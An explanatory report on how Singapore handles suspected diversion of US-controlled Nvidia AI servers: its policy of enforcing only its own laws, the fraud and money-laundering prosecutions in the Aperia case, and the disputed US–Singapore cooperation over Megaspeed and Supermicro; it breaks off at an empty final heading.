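# Singapore's cooperation with US export-control enforcement on AI chips

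## What does Singapore enforce, and what does it leave to the United States?

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and US officials suspect that some of these chips have reached Chinese buyers through companies in Singapore. Singapore does not enforce US export controls, but its police and customs officers investigate fraud and false declarations in Singapore. Since early 2025, it has also exchanged requests and information about shipments of AI servers with the US Commerce and Justice Departments. Each government applies its own law but often needs records that only the other can get.

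### How US rules apply to a server abroad

US export controls require companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods abroad. In October 2022 the US government extended them to the most powerful AI chips bound for China, arguing that the Chinese military could use the computing power to develop weapons, and it has changed the limits several times since. Many of these chips come from the US company Nvidia, and buyers usually get them inside finished servers. Gao and Hawkins (2025) explain in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* that Nvidia relies on firms such as Dell and Supermicro to build the servers, and that those firms sell to data-centre operators directly or through intermediaries.

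The licence requirement still applies after a server has left the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces the controls, distinguishes in its description of the *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* between export, "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and transfer within a foreign country. A Malaysian company that sends a controlled server on to Shanghai may therefore need a US licence, even if it has no office or staff in America. BIS can refuse the licence, fine a company that shipped without one, or put a foreign firm on its Entity List, after which anyone exporting to that firm needs an extra licence that BIS usually refuses. The Justice Department (DOJ) handles criminal cases, which the FBI investigates. Neither department has police powers in Singapore.

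### Singapore's policy in its own words

In April 2026 a member of parliament asked whether the government was investigating Singapore companies for possible breaches of US export controls. The Ministry of Home Affairs, which is responsible for the police, replied in *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026) that Singapore "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws". The ministry added that it expects companies operating in Singapore to take other countries' export controls into account in their international business, and that it does not condone businesses "deliberately using their association with Singapore" to get round those controls.

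MHA restated the policy on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), a statement about a Singapore company under police investigation over server purchases. This time the ministry referred to "unilateral export controls", meaning controls that one country sets by itself. It also dropped the word "deliberately" and said it does not condone evading such controls "through fraud or dishonest practices". The newer wording is closer to Singapore law, under which evading a US rule is not in itself an offence but lying to evade it can be. The ministry added, "Where there is evidence of breaches of Singapore law, we take firm action."

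It is less clear what a company must do to "take into account" such controls. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore's approach to export controls* (2025), Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament on 18 February 2025 that "we currently do not have legal obligations" to enforce them. Answering follow-up questions the same day, he went a good deal further and said that companies were "expected to abide by" them. Singapore Customs is more permissive in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), which leaves firms that deal with countries under unilateral sanctions to decide "in the light of their own commercial interests". Singapore attaches no penalty to any of these statements, so a company that ignores US controls without deceiving anyone in Singapore risks only American enforcement.

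The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, explained the reasoning in the same debate, recorded in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025). He argued that some 200 countries could each issue export measures and that Singapore has no duty to enforce them all. It enforces what many states have agreed together, because a small state depends on multilateral rules. He also wanted to be able to "say the same thing in Beijing and Washington". If Singapore had agreed to enforce the American controls, it would have found it harder to refuse to enforce the Chinese ones. Controls from both countries were a practical concern by February 2026, when a member of parliament asked how the government helped firms cope with US technology restrictions and China's export controls on rare earths. The trade ministry answered in its *Written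 reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore-based firms* (2026) that it issues advisories and runs outreach programmes.

Balakrishnan limited this neutrality, saying Singapore would not countenance "evasion, deception, false declarations or even mis-accounting" and would act on them.

### The Singapore laws that can apply

The heaviest penalty in these laws is for fraud by false representation, under section 424B of the Penal Code, which carries up to 20 years in prison, a fine, or both. Between February 2025 and July 2026, Singapore charged four people and four companies with offences that included this one. Shanmugam told reporters in March 2025 that fraud means making false statements to induce someone to act as they otherwise would not have (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025). The person deceived may be either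 a customs officer who relies on a declared destination or a seller. Gao and Hawkins reported that the men then facing charges were accused of misleading server suppliers about the real end-users.

Customs law separately punishes incorrect declarations. Tan told Parliament that contraventions involving strategic goods that can bring criminal penalties include shipping without a permit, false or misleading documents, and incorrect declarations.

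That permit comes from the Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002, Singapore's own export-control law, which covers arms and "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military applications. The control list has 149 categories, according to *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls* (Feroz, 2025), a presentation for Singapore Customs. Exporting any listed item requires a permit. Transshipment, the movement of goods through Singapore on their way elsewhere, requires one only if the goods are on a separate schedule, stay in a free trade zone for more than 21 days (if they came by air) or 45 days (by sea), or move between two such zones. Any item, listed or not, needs a permit if the trader knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that it will be used in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them. A first conviction for shipping without a permit carries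 a fine of up to S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater, and up to two years in prison, a tenth of the maximum prison term for fraud.

Official documents imply that Singapore's list of strategic goods has no entry aimed at advanced AI chips. Singapore Customs takes the dual-use part of the current list, in force since 1 December 2025, from the European Union's 2024 list, which combines the items controlled by four multilateral regimes. Tan placed the US chip controls outside those regimes and cited them as an example of a unilateral measure. The US Bureau of Industry and Security likewise tells US exporters, in *Singapore Import Rules and "Red Flag" Indicators*, that Singapore's list generally corresponds to the multilaterally controlled items on the US list. So if the United States alone controls a chip for its AI computing power, that does not make the chip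 a strategic good in Singapore. A particular server might still match another entry, such as one covering encryption functions, so the trader has to compare its specifications with the list.

Malaysia has gone further than Singapore and has had a control category for AI chips, 3U090, since 14 July 2025 (Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, 2025). The category excludes chips that score below 4,800 on "total processing performance" and are not designed or marketed for data centres. The score is twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 2 × 1,000 × 8 = 16,000.

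### One server, three outcomes

Suppose a Singapore trading firm buys a US-made server containing controlled Nvidia chips and ships it to Malaysia, and the server then goes to a data centre in China without the required US licence. The shipment from Malaysia to China breaks US law regardless of what anyone wrote in the Singapore paperwork, and since July 2025 it may also break Malaysian law. Which offences Singapore can prosecute depends on what that paperwork contains.

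Suppose the trading firm honestly declared Malaysia as the final destination, and its Malaysian customer later resold the server. Singapore has no fraud to charge, because nobody deceived Singapore Customs or the supplier. Even if the firm asked its customer too few questions, it only failed to follow official advice. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), a circular issued that April, encourages firms to screen end-users and watch for warning signs such as abnormal shipping routes, but does not require them to.

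But if the firm knew from the start that the server was going to China and declared Malaysia anyway, it made a false statement in Singapore to a Singapore agency. That can be both a false declaration and an offence under section 424B. Singapore prosecutors would have to prove that the firm lied about the destination, but not that it breached US export controls. The papers in Singapore show only that the server left for Malaysia. "We have no visibility beyond our borders," Shanmugam said in March 2025, explaining why Singapore had asked both the United States and Malaysia for information. US prosecutors could also pursue the firm for its part in the unlicensed shipment to China.

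In the remaining case, the server matches an entry on Singapore's own control list, so the firm needs a Singapore permit to export it. Exporting it without one is an offence under section 5 of the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, even if the declaration is accurate. A Singapore permit does not replace a US licence, nor the reverse, so a firm can comply with one country's law and still break the other's. But if AI chips as such are not on the list, few of the disputed shipments will involve a permit violation, and most cases will have to rest on fraud or false declaration.

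### Cooperation before the server cases

Officials from the two countries had worked together on export controls for years before 2025. BIS keeps an export control officer at the US Embassy in Singapore, one of eleven such positions around the world. The post covers eight countries, including Malaysia, according to *ECO*, the bureau's page for it, so the same small office is responsible for both ends of the Singapore–Malaysia route. These officers make end-use checks, visits that confirm who has the goods and how they use them. The checks take place either before the Commerce Department decides on an application (a pre-license check) or after delivery (a post-shipment verification). BIS made a post-shipment verification at Megaspeed in June 2025, which MHA describes as voluntary.

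The two governments also explain the rules to companies together. The agenda of the *Joint Industry Outreach Seminar on Strategic Trade Management* (2018), which the United States, Japan and Singapore held at a Singapore hotel that December, has the BIS officer from the embassy opening the day. Feroz gave his presentation at a seminar of the same name in November 2025. Shanmugam has described such outreach as telling companies in Singapore how US export controls may apply to them, which means that Singapore helps to publicise rules it will not enforce. (The April 2025 advisory was "joint" in a narrower sense: Singapore's trade ministry and its customs service issued it, with no US agency.)

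On 1 December 2014, the head of US Customs and Border Protection and the director-general of Singapore Customs signed a Customs Mutual Assistance Agreement. *U.S. Customs and Border Protection, Singapore Sign Customs Agreements* (2014) records it as one of three customs agreements signed that day, and the U.S. Department of State lists it in its treaty series as *Customs* (2015). According to Customs Today, the agreement allows the two sides to exchange information and to help each other prevent and investigate customs offences. The parties are the two governments, but the full title indicates that the assistance is between their customs administrations. Neither BIS and DOJ, which handle the chip cases on the American side, nor Singapore's police are customs administrations. Tan told Parliament that Singapore's foreign ministry and customs service also had arrangements with US counterparts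 for investigating "companies of interest", and that Customs helps foreign investigators "to the extent our law permits".

### Why Singapore drew attention in early 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model whose capabilities led US officials to ask which chips DeepSeek had used. Howard Lutnick, the incoming commerce secretary, suggested that DeepSeek had evaded US export controls, and Bloomberg reported that officials were investigating whether it had bought Nvidia chips through third parties in Singapore. Singapore's trade ministry responded on 1 February. According to Digital Policy Alert's *MTI statement on whether DeepSeek acquired US export-controlled Nvidia chips*, the ministry cited Nvidia's view that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore. Members of the US House of Representatives were also pressing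 the matter. At the March press conference, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter told Shanmugam that they had identified Singapore as a possible third country in the trade, and asked how it planned to clear its reputation.

Nvidia's accounts made the suspicion look plausible, because they attributed 22% of the company's revenue for August to October 2024 to Singapore, a city-state of about six million people. Tan told Parliament that the figure reflected where customers were billed, and that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in that quarter. Fortune (2025) reported him as saying that most of those products went to major enterprises and the government. For the full financial year to January 2025, Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site, puts the amount billed to Singapore at $23.7 billion, or 18% of revenue, and shipments there at less than 2%. On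 those figures, at least $21 billion worth of products billed to Singapore went elsewhere.

Multinational companies commonly centralise their invoices in a regional hub, as Tan pointed out, so a gap of that kind is not evidence of smuggling. The opposition member Jamus Lim, who pressed the government on the figures, also attributed them to legitimate accounting practices. Since the third quarter of its 2026 financial year, Nvidia has sorted revenue by the location of customers' headquarters instead of the place of billing, according to the *Segment Information* note to its accounts.

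Tan's figures do not rule out diversion either. They show that few Nvidia products stayed in Singapore, but not where the rest ended up. They also cover only Nvidia's own sales. A server maker that has bought the chips can sell the finished server to a Singapore firm in a separate transaction. In the case Shanmugam described in March 2025, the servers came from Dell and Supermicro and then went on to Malaysia. Shipments by that route may not appear in either percentage.

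## What did Shanmugam say Singapore would act on?

K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said on 3 March 2025 that Singapore would act on breaches of its own law, particularly false statements about where servers were going. He was speaking at a press conference about three men charged with fraud four days earlier. He also asked the United States for records and offered to support any American investigation.

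### The press conference of 3 March 2025

Shanmugam said the case began with an anonymous tip-off that did not come "from any country or sovereign entity" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). Officers carried out raids on 26 February and arrested three people, and prosecutors charged them the next day. A Reuters reporter put the totals at 22 locations and nine arrests, but Shanmugam did not confirm the figures and asked the reporter to write in.

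Two of the three men are Singaporeans who worked at Aperia International, a Singapore company that bought servers. Alan Wei Zhaolun was its chief executive and Aaron Woon Guo Jie was its head of sales. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who, according to the police, controlled another Singapore company, Luxuriate Your Life. According to court documents described in The Straits Times' *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia*, prosecutors initially accused Li of lying to a supplier in 2023 by saying the servers would go to Luxuriate Your Life. They accused Wei and Woon of conspiring to lie to a different supplier about where its servers would end up.

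Shanmugam stated little as fact beyond the servers' route. Dell and Supermicro, he said, had supplied them to companies based in Singapore, and they had then gone to Malaysia. He presented two other points as assessments: that someone may have misrepresented the final destination, and that the servers "may contain" items under US export controls. Asked about Nvidia, he said the servers might contain its chips and added, "I think that's the highest I can put it at".

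Press reports soon made the claim sound more certain. The Straits Times that day used "likely" in its headline and text where the minister had said "may". By July 2026, Chua (2026) was reporting in *Nvidia chips case* that the authorities had said "most likely".

He would not say whether the servers had reached China. When a Bloomberg reporter asked about China and DeepSeek, he replied that Singapore would share such information at an appropriate time if it had any. He said there was some basis for assuming that the servers had left Malaysia, but he did not want to speculate. He also did not know how many servers there were. He reminded the *Wall Street Journal* that the servers had gone from Singapore "to a country other than China". That was true of the only leg he knew about, but it does little to show whether the servers were diverted, since he had just explained that he did not know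 where they went next.

### What he asked for and what he offered

Singapore had asked the United States for information and documents because the suppliers had links to the United States, and had asked Malaysia for information on any onward movement. Shanmugam said the police needed the responses from both countries to investigate and potentially prosecute. The final form of the charges would also depend on those responses.

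Shanmugam said Singapore would support any US investigation if the servers did contain controlled items, though he did not say what kind of support he meant. He also said that if the US or any other country had information suggesting that someone had broken Singapore law, Singapore would be "happy to receive that information and act on it". The first offer was to help with an American case under American law. Only the second was a promise of enforcement by Singapore, and he did not offer to charge anyone for breaching US export controls.

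A reporter from *Lianhe Zaobao*, a Singapore newspaper, asked whether the police had acted at the Americans' request. Shanmugam replied, "The United States has not made any request in relation to this matter." His answer covered only this investigation, as of that date, so it does not conflict with the reports that US officials were looking into DeepSeek's purchases through Singapore at the time.

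*Nikkei Asia* asked whether Singapore would tighten its laws on moving chips and servers across borders. Shanmugam replied that "the issue is not with the law" but with enforcement, although he did not rule out changes once investigators knew more. He thought no single country could police the whole chain of sales, and each would have to enforce its own laws on its part.

### A domestic charge with American evidence

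Early in the press conference, Shanmugam mentioned speculation that the case was about evading US controls on Nvidia chips and said, "This case is unrelated." But he later said that the servers might contain controlled items and that the police needed American documents. These statements are compatible if "unrelated" refers to how the case started and what prosecutors must prove. Gao and Hawkins interpreted the word roughly this way, reporting that the case was not "tied directly" to US export controls.

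On that reading, he was right about the law. Prosecutors allege, for example, that Aperia's executives told Dell that Aperia International would be the end-user of certain servers, meaning that it would use them itself. To prove fraud, prosecutors must show that the executives said this, that it was false and that they said it dishonestly. They do not have to prove that anyone breached US controls, or even that the servers reached China, because if Aperia bought the servers to resell them, it was not the end-user, wherever they went.

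The facts still overlap with US export controls, probably because those controls are the reason suppliers ask such questions. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) reports that prosecutors brought a second charge against Wei and Woon on 6 March 2025, alleging that they had assured Supermicro that nobody except the authorised consignee or end-users would receive the goods. A company selling controlled servers has much more reason to ask for that assurance than one selling ordinary office computers, since the US licence requirement still applies when the buyer sends the servers on. Wei's lawyers have since brought foreign rules into his defence. *Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) quotes a statement in which they asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time and said the transactions had required "multi-jurisdictional regulatory compliance".

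American records matter because a supplier has its own side of the correspondence and knows what it relied on when it agreed to sell. The police identify the Dell company in the case as the Singapore branch of Dell Global B.V., so they may be able to get some of Dell's records in Singapore. Supermicro is based in the United States, and its records became a source of friction between the two governments in the investigation of Megaspeed, which also began in February 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said police in that investigation "could not rely solely on declarations made by the companies in Singapore".

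One part of Shanmugam's account does not match the charges. Asked who had been lied to, he spoke of customs-related documents and said that, if the declared destination was wrong, "our agencies would have been defrauded", though he warned reporters that he was not being comprehensive. The charges already before the court that day accused the men of lying to suppliers, and none of the charges police announced in 2026 concerns a statement to a Singapore agency. The difference affects how much foreign help prosecutors need. To prove that a customs declaration gave a false final destination, they would need evidence of what happened to the servers after Malaysia. But evidence of a resale, which may be available in Singapore, can show that a buyer was not the end-user.

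### The prosecutions

Prosecutors told the court from the start that they were waiting for material from abroad. Chua reported that at the hearing on 6 March 2025, Deputy Chief Prosecutor Ng Yiwen said investigators had seized 42 phones and computers, had asked banks for statements and were seeking help from foreign law enforcement agencies. He asked the court to keep the men in custody for eight more days. Li's lawyer objected that the foreign enquiries had nothing to do with his client. The prosecutor answered that Li might collude with others or contaminate evidence, and the judge granted the extension. A week later the court offered the men bail of between S$600,000 and S$1 million, according to *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud* (Devaraj, 2025).

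The court then adjourned the case three times, for about eight weeks each time. On 2 May prosecutors asked for time to gather more evidence and said they might add charges (Free Malaysia Today, *Prosecutors may widen charges in Singapore Nvidia fraud case*, 2025). On 27 June they said the police had new documents to review and needed responses from "overseas parties" (Yong, Reuters). On 22 August they cited the "significant scale" of the investigations (Alkhatib, *Nvidia chips probe*, 2025), and the court set a pre-trial conference for 17 October. The delays fit Shanmugam's warning that the case would depend on foreign records. But the reports do not name the overseas parties, so it is unclear whether the United States, Malaysia or a private company was holding up the case.

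Prosecutors next charged Jenny Lim, Aperia International's chief financial officer, on 2 April 2026 with joining the alleged conspiracy against Dell. Police had by then looked into 22 individuals and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026).

The case grew much larger in July. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) added a third supplier, Asus, and announced the first charges against companies. It dates the Aperia executives' false statements to between November 2023 and February 2025, the month of the raids. Li allegedly lied about somewhat different things, telling Supermicro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out, and that he was only an employee of the company.

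Prosecutors accuse Wei of putting about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards a house worth about S$55 million. Police have barred the sale of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

According to Hess (2026), in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*, Wei pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers said that he and the three Aperia companies would contest every charge. Hess also described the case as one about rerouting the servers to China, but the police announcement of July 2026 mentions neither China nor Malaysia. The Edge Singapore reported that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Supermicro or Asus of wrongdoing.

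Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said on 12 November 2026 that four people and four companies had been charged. The next day, prosecutors charged Shi Bingzhe and two companies in which he was a senior officer, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, bringing the totals to five people and six companies. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that the two companies had acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Police say Shi had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. The new charges are for money laundering, which carries a maximum of 10 years in prison per count for an individual, compared with 20 for fraud. They also bear on the earlier charges, because proof that Aperia International resold the 917 servers would be strong evidence that it was not their end-user.

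The charges that police had announced by 13 November 2026 were as follows.

| Defendant | Role | Charges |
|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei Zhaolun | Chief executive, Aperia group | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon Guo Jie | Head of sales, Aperia group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | Chief financial officer, Aperia group | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controller, Luxuriate Your Life | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 1 over access to a bank account, 1 over a director's duties |
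| Aperia International | Server buyer | 5 of fraud |
| Aperia Cloud Services (II) | Server buyer | 2 of fraud |
| A-Speed Infotech | Server buyer | 1 of fraud |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Server buyer | 2 of fraud |
| Shi Bingzhe | Director, Superphi; chief operating officer, NJ Global Financial | 41 of consenting to the companies' money laundering |
| Superphi | Bought from Aperia International | 6 of money laundering |
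| NJ Global Financial | Bought from Aperia International | 35 of money laundering |

Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). The last publicly listed hearing for Wei and the Aperia companies was a pre-trial conference on 14 August 2026. More than twenty months after the first arrests, there was no report of a verdict against any defendant.

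### The US indictment and the answer of April 2026

The United States also brought a case involving Supermicro. On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment charging three people with conspiring to violate export controls: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a senior vice president and board member of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a Taiwan-based sales manager; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant. It said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government.

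Singapore prosecutors allege that buyers deceived Supermicro as their supplier, while US prosecutors have charged people inside the company. Neither Supermicro's statement nor Singapore's response to the indictment links the two sets of sales. If the sales turned out to be connected, Supermicro's internal records could help either side in the Singapore case. Shanmugam defined fraud as inducing someone to act by a false statement, so a defendant could argue that Supermicro was not induced by anything on the form if its staff knew the real buyer.

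Louis Chua, a member of parliament, asked whether US authorities had told the government of any people or entities in Singapore involved in the indictment. In a written answer of 8 April 2026, published by the Ministry of Home Affairs, Shanmugam said the US "has not approached the Singapore Government to share information" of that kind. He answered Chua's other question, about investigations into breaches of US controls, only by stating the general policy. He did not mention the server investigation, although the police had announced the charge against Lim six days earlier.

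Shanmugam's answer covered only information that the US might have volunteered about one indictment. He did not mention the help with Supermicro that Singapore had been requesting since July 2025. Thirteen months earlier, he had offered to act on information from the US, and by his account none had arrived about this case. He did not rule out that a Singapore company or person was involved in it.

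## What did the two governments ask of each other over Megaspeed?

Singapore asked the United States to help it get information from the server maker Supermicro, and says it received little. US officials visited Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, in June 2025 and say they questioned its chief executive. By then both governments had been investigating the company separately for months. Neither has announced charges against it.

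### The company and its former chief executive

Megaspeed International sells cloud computing, running servers that customers use over the internet. *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* (Garekar, 2026) cites reports that the company bought high-end Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars. Megaspeed came under public scrutiny in October 2025, when news organisations reported that US authorities were investigating whether it had helped Chinese customers get restricted chips.

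Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is a Hong Kong resident who was Megaspeed's chief executive and chairperson, and one of the people who controlled it. Both governments published details of their investigations in November 2026. By then, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, had admitted to a relationship with her, and news organisations had reported that US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Beijing denies the allegation.

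Megaspeed said on 15 November that Alice Huang had left the company on 30 August 2025 and that it conducted a "legitimate and lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says that police investigated her over possible offences by the company, because of her position there, and not over suspected espionage.

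### Two investigations of one company

Singapore gave its account on 12 November 2026. The US Commerce and Justice Departments gave theirs in a joint statement dated 16 November (Department of Justice, 2026).

| | Singapore's account | US account |
|---|---|---|
| Start of investigation | February 2025, by police and customs | 2024, by the Commerce Department |
| Suspected offence | False declarations over server purchases, and related offences | Breaches of US export controls |
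| June 2025 check | A voluntary check by BIS | An "enforcement action" by BIS together with Singapore officers |
| Interview with Huang | Police interviewed her the same day | BIS agents interviewed her |
| What followed | Repeated requests for US help with Supermicro | The Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation |
| Help given to Singapore | "Limited information or assistance" on Supermicro | Not mentioned |

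According to MHA, companies under investigation had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia without putting them on the Singapore market. Both governments wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else. Singapore police were investigating because this would have contradicted declarations made in Singapore, while the Americans were interested because the onward shipment might have needed a US licence.

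The Commerce Department says it opened its investigation after finding suspicious activity through its own monitoring. The investigation was therefore already under way on 3 March 2025, when Shanmugam told reporters that the United States had made no request about the server case he was announcing. Singapore says it learned of the American interest in Megaspeed only in June, so its police investigated the company for about four months without knowing that the Commerce Department was doing the same. Neither government has said when the United States learned of Singapore's investigation.

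In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its "direct or indirect" sales to Megaspeed. Indirect sales would include chips that reached Megaspeed inside other manufacturers' servers. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the following month. The joint statement lists these events in order but does not say what the records showed or whether the request led Nvidia to stop selling to Megaspeed.

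### The check of 24 June 2025

Both governments agree that BIS made a check at Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs says it was a voluntary post-shipment verification on 24 June, with Huang present. The US departments call it an "on-site, in-person, end-use check" and then "this enforcement action".

Both descriptions can be accurate. BIS has no police powers in Singapore, so it needed Megaspeed's consent, although a company that refused might have found it harder to get US licences later. The check was also a step in an American investigation of suspected export-control offences. Each government had a reason for its choice of words. If Singapore had described the check as an American enforcement action on its own territory, it would have had to explain how that fit its policy on US export controls. The Commerce Department was facing press reports that it had halted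 its Megaspeed investigation, and "enforcement action" made its work sound more forceful.

The accounts also differ on who took part in the check. The US departments say BIS agents made it "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials" and interviewed Huang. MHA attributes the check to BIS alone and says Singapore police interviewed Huang that day as part of their own investigation. Officers from the two countries may have interviewed Huang together or separately. If Singapore officers joined the check, BIS presumably told them about it beforehand. MHA's statement that Singapore first learned of the American interest through the check would then be accurate only if "the check" includes the preparations for the visit.

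Neither government has disclosed what BIS found. BIS makes such checks to locate the goods, but according to MHA, the servers had gone to Malaysia. The police interview on the same day suggests that the officers visited Megaspeed in Singapore. If so, they could have examined documents and asked questions, but probably could not have counted the servers.

Police impounded Huang's passport the same day, under section 112 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code. MHA explains that she was not based in Singapore and that police wanted to make sure she would be available for their investigation. They kept the passport for eight months. Neither statement mentions a US request during that time to hold her, question her again or hand her over.

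### Singapore's requests about Supermicro

On 7 July 2025, thirteen days after the check, Singapore police and the Attorney-General's Chambers, which conducts prosecutions, raised Supermicro at a meeting with US authorities. According to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, police had sought information about the company, which had provided "limited cooperation", and they asked the Americans for help getting more. From September 2025 they repeated the request several times to DOJ and the FBI. Sixteen months after the July meeting, the ministry said Singapore had still received only limited information or assistance.

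MHA's complaint is specific to Supermicro. The ministry did not say that the United States had refused all help with Megaspeed, and "limited" implies that Singapore received some. CBS News' *Singapore held Alice Huang's passport for months, but got little help* (2026) describes a broader request. According to its unnamed sources, Singapore had asked for help investigating Megaspeed's suspected sales of Nvidia chips and received little.

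Supermicro rejected the criticism. "Megaspeed is not, and has never been, a Supermicro customer," a spokesperson told Gerut (2026), in *Super Micro, run by Jensen Huang's friend*. The company also said it had "fully cooperated" with US and Taiwanese officials. It made a weaker claim about Singapore, that it had volunteered information and was "engaging with all requests". This does not directly contradict MHA, because a company can engage with a request without supplying everything requested.

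The denial that Megaspeed was a customer does not contradict MHA's statement either. MHA said that information about Supermicro was relevant to the police investigations, not that Megaspeed had bought anything directly from the company. Megaspeed could have acquired Supermicro servers from a distributor or another buyer. Gerut notes reports that federal prosecutors in Manhattan are looking into whether entities linked to Huang helped smuggle Supermicro hardware into China, which also would not require Megaspeed to have been a direct customer.

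The US government has not publicly answered the complaint. When Garekar asked about it, the FBI did not respond. DOJ referred her to its March 2026 announcement of charges against three people linked to Supermicro and declined to add anything. The State Department said it had nothing to add on cooperation between the two investigations. The joint statement two days later did not mention Supermicro, although its stated aims included correcting "inaccurate information circulating in public reporting".

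The March indictment suggests one possible reason for holding back. US prosecutors must have been investigating people at Supermicro for some time before they unsealed it, so they may have been unwilling to share evidence about the company with another government while Singapore was asking for it. That reason would still have applied after March, because the company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty and is now due to stand trial in March 2027. But no US official has given this explanation.

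Singapore's ministers have been careful not to accuse the Americans of bad faith. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, was in Washington on 12 and 13 November, as MHA published its statement. She met Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, and Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state. Her ministry said that she and Landau had "discussed the facts of the case" and would keep communicating about Megaspeed. It did not disclose which facts or what they planned next.

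At a public event on 16 November, the moderator asked Teo whether Washington had explained why it was not cooperating. She said that Supermicro had given very little support, but she declined to speculate about the motives of DOJ or the FBI. She said such agencies "often have reasons" for providing or withholding information, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). When asked whether US officials had changed their stance since the case became public, she pointed to the agreement with Landau to keep lines of communication open, but did not say that any new information had arrived.

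Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was similarly restrained on 24 November, the day after the Commerce Department moved to put Megaspeed on its Entity List. Asked at a press conference in Canberra whether the United States had done enough, he said, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming" (Wong Pei Ting, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*, Straits Times, 2026). His remark was milder than MHA's complaint and referred to Singapore's information requests in general, without singling out Supermicro.

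### The handover from Commerce to Justice

In the months when Singapore was asking for help, DOJ took over the American investigation from the Commerce Department. The joint statement says only that this happened after the June check. Ana Swanson and Devlin Barrett described a more troubled handover in *The New York Times* on 9 November 2026, a week before the departments issued their statement.

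*Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a newspaper's report on the case. In August 2025 Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents on the case and wrote that Jeff Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about it. The agents declined to meet Teter and forwarded his emails to Kessler. A Commerce official told the newspaper that Kessler replied by telling them to keep following procedure strictly. Some officials nevertheless thought that Kessler's contact with Nvidia had broken procedure and might taint the investigation. DOJ then asked Commerce to pause its work.

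An extract from the same article, reproduced in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), dates the halt to late 2025. The newspaper's sources said officials had moved the case to DOJ quickly to avoid compromising it. By their account, Nvidia's email set off the events that led to the halt, but DOJ was trying to protect the investigation.

Much of this rests on unnamed officials. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), an online log of the case, classifies the pause as an allegation and records the Commerce Department's reply that it had acted "strictly by the book". The joint statement neither confirms nor denies a pause. It says the two departments are "working together", which could be true even if Commerce had stopped work for a time.

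Insiders quoted in a later CBS News report, *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), accused Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies of obstructing investigations. They alleged that cases had "died inside Commerce" and that the department's investigators had turned to the FBI.

It is unclear whether any of this affected Singapore. MHA refers to the people at the July 2025 meeting as "US authorities" and names DOJ and the FBI only from September. Its officials may have redirected their request as the case changed hands, or they may have gone to DOJ and the FBI simply because those agencies handle criminal investigations. A disrupted American inquiry could have been slow to answer a foreign request, but neither government has blamed the handover for the lack of help.

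### The decision on Huang

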